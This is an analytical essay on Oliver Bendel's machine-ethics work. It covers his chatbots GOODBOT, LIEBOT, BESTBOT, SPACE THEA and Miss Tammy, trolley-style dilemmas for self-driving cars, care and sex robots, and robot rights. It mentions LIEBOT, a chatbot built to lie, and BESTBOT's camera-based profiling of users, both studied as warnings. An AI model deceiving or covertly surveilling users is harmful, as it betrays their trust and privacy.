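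Large language models often state falsehoods that nobody asked for, which people call hallucination. Bendel doesn't count hallucinating machines as Munchausen machines in the strict sense, because there is no intent, or at least hardly any way to prove it. They also work differently from LIEBOT, which needed a true statement to start from, whereas a language model can produce a false one without first finding the truth. Bendel thinks that chatbots whose makers have manipulated them come very close to LIEBOT, and says that ChatGPT and similar systems follow a political agenda. But an ideological slant can also come from the training data, so by his own criterion he would have to show that somebody intended it.

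### BESTBOT and the camera

BESTBOT was meant to combine GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's technology. GOODBOT relied only on what users typed, and people in trouble don't always type the truth. BESTBOT would therefore also use users' laptop or phone cameras to observe them.

Bendel (2018) explained the plan in the trade magazine Netzwoche. BESTBOT would estimate the user's age from their face and use simpler language with a child. It could also estimate gender, though Bendel saw a danger of stereotyping. Most importantly, it would compare the emotion in the user's face with the text they wrote. If the two matched, the conversation could continue normally or stay at a low level of escalation. If they conflicted, BESTBOT would have to escalate or de-escalate. In an invented example, a user might write "I'm fine" while looking miserable, and BESTBOT would ask again.

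Bendel, Studer and Richards (2019) report in *The Bestbot project* that the finished prototype analysed text and combined facial recognition with emotion recognition. Bendel had also considered analysing the user's voice and keystrokes, but neither is among the functions they list. They call text analysis and facial recognition powerful tools for identifying problems. There is no known user trial to support this. A trial would have to count how often the system misidentifies a feeling from the camera image, since some people, as Bendel notes, have a poker face.

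Bendel and colleagues describe BESTBOT as "a moral machine with some immoral implications". The camera it uses to detect despair can also identify a person and, over time, help build a personality profile, even in places where people expect privacy, such as their home. Users usually don't know how the system works or where their data goes, though the operator does. Bendel thinks operators should tell users about the analysis or have BESTBOT explain it, but he expects some to refuse because informed users might switch off the camera. He considers it acceptable for users to give a nickname, but irresponsible to demand their real name.

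All this makes rule 6 much harder to follow than it was for GOODBOT. According to The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma*, users can turn BESTBOT off and delete the data, but Bendel warns against trusting such chatbots in general because it's unclear who is behind them. He deliberately built this danger into BESTBOT, as he had with LIEBOT.

### SPACE THEA's sympathy

SPACE THEA is a voice assistant for astronauts on a flight to Mars, who may have no professional help when they are frightened or lonely. Martin Spathelf developed it at FHNW in 2021 with Google's tools for speech and dialogue. *The SPACE THEA Project* (Spathelf and Bendel, 2022) describes seven scenarios, including an engine failure, a morning greeting, insults and an astronaut who isn't doing well. The team brainstormed the scenarios without experts on space travel.

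SPACE THEA's voice is synthetic, female and Canadian, and the team chose it by personal preference. They wanted to make it more expressive with a markup language for speech, but Google's tools allowed only a few changes. SPACE THEA reacts only to words and can't detect tone of voice. If an astronaut says sadly that he is fine, it expresses pleasure. In the engine scenario, it treats the stammered repetition of "I don't" as a sign of stress.

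SPACE THEA is supposed to be sincere, but when it says "I'm sorry", it is in effect lying, since it feels nothing. Spathelf and Bendel reply that people wrote the sentence and may have meant it honestly when they put themselves in the assistant's place. This applies Paganini's argument about proxies to sympathy, where it works less well. Although a company can intend today to deceive next year's customers, a programmer can hardly feel sorry for a particular astronaut whose trouble hasn't happened yet, only for astronauts in such situations in general.

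Spathelf and Bendel also want users to be able to forget, to some extent, that they aren't talking to a human. This is hard to reconcile with GOODBOT's first rule, although SPACE THEA may point out that it is a machine. They did not test whether SPACE THEA helps anyone, and they say its effectiveness "is not empirically proven".

### From written rules to prompts

GOODBOT, LIEBOT, BESTBOT and SPACE THEA relied on rules or dialogues that people had written. A large language model can answer almost anything without them, and its provider has usually trained some moral restrictions into it already. Bendel uses "moral prompt engineering" to mean adding further moral rules to such a model through written instructions and documents, without retraining it. *Towards Moral Prompt Engineering* compares this to turning a tamed tiger into a house cat, and warns that a house cat can still scratch.

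The main example is Miss Tammy, a customised version of ChatGPT for pupils who quarrel online. *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering* (Rellstab and Bendel, 2025) describes how Myriam Rellstab made it. She defined its roles as coach, mentor and tutor, listed questions that pupils might ask, and wrote 50 instructions, such as to explain online manners with examples suited to the pupils' age. She also collected netiquettes, which are rules of polite behaviour online, from the websites of Swiss schools. Miss Tammy can look things up in these while answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The netiquettes guide its behaviour and provide a standard for judging what the pupils do. Finally, Rellstab added sample dialogues. In one, a pupil wants to start a hate page about a teacher, and a classmate suggests talking to the teacher or the school management instead.

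Unlike most of Bendel's chatbots, Miss Tammy was compared with another chatbot in a user test. Twenty pupils aged 14 to 16 tried either Miss Tammy or the standard GPT-4o. They gave Miss Tammy an average of 5.38 out of 6 for politeness and appropriateness, against 4.47 for GPT-4o. About 98% of Miss Tammy's answers were clearly worded, compared with 88% of GPT-4o's.

This is encouraging, but with so few pupils and a different group for each chatbot, the gap may partly reflect differences between the groups. The result also mainly shows that a chatbot instructed to be polite is polite. It is harder to tell whether Miss Tammy settles real quarrels. Rellstab and Bendel acknowledge that the group was small and that a language model's answers vary between conversations. They add that the pupils had no say in the moral standards, whereas users of the earlier chatbot MOBO could set its rules in a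 menu.

The new method also made the team dependent on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's editing tool changed Rellstab's instructions after she had finished them, and early in 2025 the uploaded files disappeared from many customised versions of ChatGPT, so the team had to rebuild Miss Tammy. A designer, by contrast, could predict what GOODBOT would do by reading its word list.

In the Animal Whisperer project, Nick Zbinden used GPT-4o to make three apps that assess the body language and surroundings of cows, horses and dogs. Robophilosophy's *Cow Whisperer, Horse Whisperer, and Dog Whisperer* gives the example of advising a hiker not to cross a pasture with a mother cow in it. The apps are meant to protect both people and animals, but somebody could get hurt if an app wrongly judges a situation to be safe, so such apps need field tests with people who know the animals.

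Bendel's students have also built chatbots for dead and endangered languages, which he classes separately from the moral ones. Robophilosophy's *Start of the ECHO Project* describes @ve for Latin, @llegra for Vallader (a form of Romansh from eastern Switzerland) and kAIxo for Basque. Nicolas Lluis Araya used Basque film subtitles as source material for kAIxo.

### How today's chatbots answer people in crisis

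Looking back, Bendel says that GOODBOT's strategies, from offering support to giving an emergency number, "still seem to be effective". This is his impression rather than a test result. As early as 2013 he discussed whether a chatbot should call the police automatically, but he considers this risky and hard to carry out with millions of users.

Others have since tested large language models on the problem he raised in 2012. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions directly and never answered the riskiest ones directly, a far better result than Bendel's student got. But the chatbots did not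 reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. GOODBOT's graded levels were meant to handle these intermediate cases, though nobody knows whether they would have worked.

Chatbots' safeguards can also fail in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

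GOODBOT was much worse than a language model at understanding what users wrote, but it kept a running score, so an alarming sentence still counted an hour later. A developer could combine the two by having a language model judge each message while a separate program keeps the score and decides when to give out the phone number.

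## Which decisions does Bendel want to keep from machines?

Bendel has no objection to a vacuum cleaner that follows its owner's morals while the owner is at work. His bpb essay in APuZ (2018) says that such machines move in "closed or half-open worlds" and make simple decisions. Few things can happen in a living room, so designers can plan for most of them, but a city street is much harder to predict. According to Straumann (2016), in *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse*, a collection of posts from an FHNW blog, Bendel told Der Spiegel that it would be fatal to leave complex moral decisions to machines.

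Bendel doesn't rule out open environments altogether, since manageable situations can arise there too, as with the car that brakes for animals. He is much stricter when a machine's decision could kill someone.

In March 2016 he told another newspaper, Der Sonntag, that he would ban self-driving cars from cities for the time being and let them drive between cities, on straight roads such as motorways. He wanted them to keep the steering wheel and pedals, which Google planned to remove, so that people could still intervene. Two years later he advised limiting them to motorways for the next 20 years. He told Teachtoday that city driving is communication, because people wave, wink and smile at one another. He knew of a driverless shuttle in the Swiss town of Sion, but it ran slowly and on virtual tracks.

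Later experience has not supported this advice. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried paying passengers through Phoenix and San Francisco for years without a driver, and it opened its service on city streets long before it added motorways. This is probably in part because a slow car can usually stop when its software can't determine what to do, while stopping on a motorway is dangerous. But Bendel's case against letting cars choose between human victims doesn't depend on how well the cars drive.

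### Sorting and counting people

In 2012 Bendel turned the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one, into what he calls the robot car problem. In his version, two adults who don't belong together and three children are on the road and the path beside it, and the car will hit at least one of them. He presented the problem in Prague in early 2013, along with the accident formula that one of his students had written for the car.

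The formula could "qualify" people, which means sorting them by features such as sex, age and appearance. It could also "quantify" them, which means counting the potential victims and setting them off against each other. Bendel rejects both, because sorting people usually discriminates against some of them, and anyone who counts them has to explain why three people must be worth more than two. In his answers to a committee of the German parliament, *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, Bendel (2016) also warned about utilitarian principles, which judge an action by its total benefit. He wrote that they often help people reach a rational judgment but partly conflict with continental European feeling, and that the good of a group does not always justify sacrificing an individual.

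When Teachtoday asked Bendel how a self-driving car should decide in matters of life and death, he answered, "It should not decide." He said it should brake for a person on the road, and he advised restraint beyond that.

The obvious reply is that the car will follow some rule whether or not anybody chose it with victims in mind. LaCroix (2022) sets out this argument in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. If a car is about to crash and no path saves everyone, it has to do something, so somebody must have programmed or trained it to do that, however rare such crashes are. In *Roboterethik*, Loh attributes a similar thought to Wallach and Allen, who hold that a driverless train already "judges" if its makers programmed it to stop for people on the track. Bendel concedes the point. In APuZ, he adapts the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick's claim that people cannot *not* communicate, writing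 that a self-driving car cannot not decide. Even if it drives straight on, its developer has made that decision for it.

He also noticed that the problem is worse for machines. A crash may happen too fast for a human driver to face a moral question, but the question does arise for a car that can compare braking, swerving and driving on in that moment.

The car must therefore have some rule, and "it should not decide" makes more sense as a limit on what that rule may take into account. The car may brake, but it may not count or sort the people in front of it. Such a car still has foreseeable victims. Suppose its brakes fail with five people ahead and one person on the only other path. If it isn't allowed to count, it stays in its lane and kills five. If none of the six knows beforehand where they will be standing, each has a five in six risk of dying from this car and a one in six risk from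 a car that counts. All six therefore have a reason to prefer the car that counts, even if they don't believe that a larger group is worth more than a smaller one.

Bendel's question about worth doesn't rebut this argument. But the argument doesn't apply to sorting, because a man of 75 knows in advance that a car which favours the young will sacrifice him, so he has no reason to agree to it. Bendel's case against sorting is therefore much stronger than his case against counting.

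The German transport minister Alexander Dobrindt set up a government ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Bendel says in ti&m's *Digital ethics*, an interview with a Swiss IT company from late 2023 or after, that the commission came to the same conclusion as he and his student had. This is nearly right, though the commission allowed for an exception. In its 2017 report, it prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting victims against one another, but it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

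Edmond Awad and colleagues take the opposing approach. Their Moral Machine experiment, an online game about unavoidable accidents, collected nearly 40 million answers from around the world. Players generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Awad and two of his co-authors then helped propose that machines settle such dilemmas by aggregating people's votes. LaCroix objects that a car's decisions aren't ethical just because they match average opinion. Bendel could add that sparing the young over the old is discrimination even if most people favour it.

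His caution also has a practical reason. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object. Sensors and software have improved since, but a system should recognise people very reliably before anyone lets it count them, let alone guess their ages.

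### Advice from machines, and blame

Bendel recommended to the parliamentary committee that decisions about people in areas other than traffic be made in two steps. The machine analyses the case and makes a suggestion, and then a human decides. He thinks people should be able to foresee and understand what the machine produces, and he doesn't believe that automated decisions in complex settings can be satisfactorily free of discrimination.

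His example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts crimes. He had little objection to forecasts about places, although residents may become uneasy if more police appear without explanation. He saw a problem with forecasts about particular people who have done nothing wrong, because the police must not treat unusual behaviour as a crime. He expected supporters of full automation to oppose the two steps on economic grounds. A busy official may also approve whatever the software suggests, which would make the second step a formality.

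Bendel also wants it to be clear who is to blame. In the ti&m interview he says that humans always bear the responsibility, but an AI system can have inventors, managers, operators and hundreds of developers. His answer is that "in some contexts, we shouldn't use autonomous systems at all", which would make it much simpler to say who is responsible. This is true, but it is only one consideration among several. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than people do, making blame easier to assign would be a poor reason not to use it.

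### Combat robots

Bendel was ambivalent about banning autonomous weapons at first. In the 2013 ict article, he praised people who campaign against certain weapons. But he warned that a ban on fully autonomous machines, like the one Human Rights Watch wanted for weapons, could hinder innovation or be impossible to enforce. The alternative was to restrict the machines or tame them with morality.

The same article shows how hard the taming would be. In its example, a drone has orders to kill every terrorist and no civilians, and the second rule takes priority. The drone finds its target in a crowd and turns away. Bendel asks whether people would still find this sensible if the terrorist flew a plane into a nuclear power station a week later. He thought it was perhaps fortunate that most drones weren't yet fully autonomous.

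By 2019 his position was clearer. In a note to *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* he writes that he favours a ban on the use of combat robots and has signed petitions for one. He does not oppose research on them, though he personally wants nothing to do with it. The later ti&m interview doesn't cover autonomous weapons, so his remark there about avoiding autonomous systems in some contexts is not evidence that his view of them had changed.

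Bendel applies the same distinction between research and use to his own lying chatbot. The distinction is harder to maintain for weapons, because defence ministries pay for much of the research, as he points out, and presumably want to use the results.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin disagrees. He has argued that robots could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers because they don't panic or take revenge. Other defenders of autonomous weapons expect them to reduce suffering and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Bendel partly agrees. In the APuZ essay, he says that one can consider a combat robot immoral in principle and still admit that it does something moral when its "artificial conscience" avoids civilian deaths. But commanders may be more willing to send a machine that spares bystanders, so better conduct in each attack doesn't guarantee fewer deaths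 overall.

### Care robots

Bendel has edited collections on care robots (*Pflegeroboter*, 2018), on love dolls and sex robots (*Maschinenliebe*, 2020) and on social robots in general (*Soziale Roboter*, 2021). He understands "social" in the same way as "intelligent" and "moral". Social robots simulate certain features and behaviour of people or animals while among people or animals. He and Jeanne Kreis explain this in *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, their chapter of a 2021 report.

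Bendel considers an extreme case for care robots, in which a patient begs a robot with an arm and fingers to kill him. Most hospitals and nursing homes would presumably not allow this. Bendel leaves the question of whether assisted dying is right to medical ethicists. As a machine ethicist, he is interested in how to build a robot that refuses an order for moral reasons. It would know how to strangle somebody but decide never to do it, however much the patient pleaded.

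The robot in this example hardly decides anything, because its designers have ruled the action out beforehand. This fits Bendel's general approach, which treats a prohibition as the simplest way to keep a decision from a machine. He proposes the same for 3D printers, which could check a file and refuse to print a pistol. The printer would first have to recognise the pistol, even if someone had split the design into harmless-looking parts.

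Bendel doesn't want robots to look after patients on their own. "It takes a tandem: human and robot", he told the magazine Strom in 2016. The robot can't supply human warmth, and a nurse can step in quickly when it makes a mistake. He likes the example of Robear, a Japanese prototype designed to work with hospital staff.

Critics such as Noel and Amanda Sharkey fear that robots will isolate the people they care for. Bendel and Kreis reply that this would happen only if the robot were the only company available, and that residents of a nursing home may even talk to each other about it. Their reply is correct but incomplete, because the home's managers decide how many nurses to employ. If they buy robots to save on staff, the tandem of nurse and robot loses the nurse. Bendel mentions lower costs as one of the tandem's advantages, so he has reason to take this risk seriously.

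### Sex robots, hugs and deception

Bendel and Kreis discuss a user who forces sex on a robot that says it doesn't want sex and perhaps resists. They think he does the robot no wrong, but that his behaviour can still be condemned, because he overrides a refusal, even if a simulated one, and because he may come to do to people what he has practised on a machine. They present this last, psychological claim as a possibility, without evidence that it happens.

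It also wouldn't be enough for manufacturers to remove the refusal, since a user whose robot always agrees could learn that he never has to ask. Kathleen Richardson, who started the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, opposes such machines altogether. Bendel and Kreis make a narrower argument, which has little bearing on love dolls, most of which can't refuse anything.

*25 Artifacts and Concepts of ME and SR* includes a more innocent idea, HUGGIE, a social robot that Bendel planned before 2020. It would touch and hug people, "especially customers", and so contribute to a good life and to economic success. Parts of it would warm up, and it would have exchangeable covers. Bendel wanted to find out what a successful hug needs besides warmth and softness, for instance vibrations, sounds or a voice. A hug may serve only one of the plan's two aims, for example by comforting a lonely person without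 selling anything, or by making a customer spend more without benefiting them.

Some critics say that humanlike robots deceive people by their appearance alone. Bendel and Kreis answer that shop-window mannequins would then be deceptive too. They suggest that deception begins when someone deliberately uses the robot's features to make people overlook or misunderstand something, and that even then the deception may be part of a game. For example, some robots give an age that suits their looks, and others give the date of their market launch.

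The comparison with mannequins suits a passive love doll better than a robot that asks how you slept and sounds pleased with the answer, since people normally take such behaviour as a sign of interest. Bendel's remedy suggests that he sees the difference. He proposes an alienation effect, an idea borrowed from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted to keep his audiences from losing themselves in the play. The robot would occasionally pause and point out that it is only a machine. Bendel told the parliamentary committee that people would accept such robots best. By 2021, though, he and Kreis acknowledged that nobody had studied whether the effect wears off, and that it might disturb the relationship between robot and user.

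### Cameras and microphones

A social robot usually has both, and it stands in the living room or next to the bed. Bendel and Kreis, following Misselhorn, describe such robots as potential spies that make privacy at home impossible. Bendel built the same problem into BESTBOT with its face analysis, but a robot can also follow people around.

They would therefore extend the robot's statement about itself to "I am only a machine, but ...". The robot would then explain that it may be connected to a cloud, that there are people and interests behind it, and that employees may read the conversation later. In an extreme case, the police could come to the door. Users would then know to keep certain things to themselves.

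This warning would help more against the microphone than the camera, because a person can decide not to mention an illness but can't easily avoid being seen taking the pills. It would also be of little use to someone with dementia. Bendel and Kreis count children, very old people and people with mental impairments as vulnerable, and they see doing without social robots in certain settings as one option.

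### Why animals can have rights and robots can't

Bendel and Kreis write, "Humans have rights, animals can have rights, robots cannot." Consciousness and the capacity to suffer matter to Bendel, and sensing things isn't enough. In the handbook chapter, he accepts that plants seem to communicate and can sense something, but he says they can't suffer or do anything consciously.

In Bendel's scheme, we can wrong an animal such as a hedgehog but don't expect it to follow moral rules, whereas a machine such as a robot mower can follow a moral rule but can't be wronged. He says machines can to some extent do more than animals, because they can weigh options and pick the right one.

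Bendel would change his mind if machines felt something, but he told Teachtoday that they never will, because feelings need a biochemical basis. In the handbook chapter, he gives his personal opinion that machines won't develop self-consciousness. If he is right about biochemistry, nothing an ordinary computer does could change his mind. The philosopher David Chalmers is among those who reject this premise. He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on its material, so a silicon system could in principle be conscious. Bendel's whole position on machine rights depends on the biochemical condition, but he doesn't argue for it in the interview. He does support research on machine consciousness, and he suspects it may find "something related" to self-consciousness.

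David Gunkel, who wrote *Robot Rights* (2018), suggests that a robot's moral standing may depend on how people relate to it. Bendel, however, thinks such a relationship gives a claim only to the robot's owner or companion.

### Superintelligence, generative AI and regulation

Bendel has worked in AI since the 1990s and says in the ti&m interview, "I've never been worried in all that time". He considers worry a poor basis for decisions and prefers to assess particular systems. He has no doubt that AI can surpass human abilities, as it has long done in chess. But if intelligence means the whole complex system of a living being, he thinks a machine would have to become like that being to match it. A superintelligence, in his terms, would be a simulation of an imagined intelligence.

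Bendel says little about existential risk in the interview. When the interviewer asks for the biggest threats, he mentions neither human extinction nor a loss of control over AI.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, is much more concerned. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), he says AI could become capable enough to be a threat unless people develop it properly. He doesn't consider this scepticism about AI, just as an engineer who keeps reactors from exploding isn't a sceptic about nuclear energy. Bendel's distinction between single abilities and a living being's intelligence doesn't address this concern, because a machine that plans and acts better than people could be dangerous without resembling them.

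Bendel sees dangers in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He says people can use it to invent new poisons and warfare agents, but also new medicines, and he expects the benefits to be huge. He is especially enthusiastic about putting language models into robots, so that they can follow orders given in ordinary words, without lengthy programming. This would bring us closer to what he calls the universal machine, a connected robot that solves many everyday problems.

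Bendel's preference for simple moral machines is hard to apply to a household robot that accepts any order. Designers can draw up 20 questions for a vacuum cleaner because it does one thing in one kind of place. The household robot may have to deal with a knife, a dog and a confused elderly person in a single afternoon. Bendel's work on moral instructions for language models is a possible start, but a chatbot can do harm only through what it says, whereas a robot can also injure someone physically, for example by dropping them.

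In June 2016, Bendel gave the parliamentary committee some fairly radical suggestions for regulation. He thought that companies might need a robot quota, and that the state should distribute the profits firms made with many robots and few employees, perhaps through an unconditional basic income. He wanted international rules against forcing people to accept implants, which he compared to the development of chemical and biological weapons. He was less hopeful about making companies publish their source code, since mostly specialists can read it and the transparency might be an illusion.

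He also supported an ethics commission, provided that its members were experts who argued methodically and didn't rely on religious belief. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* he complains that Dobrindt's commission on automated driving included an auxiliary bishop but no machine ethicist. In the later ti&m interview he talks more about industrial policy, saying that Europe neglected AI and robotics for years and now needs its own language models.
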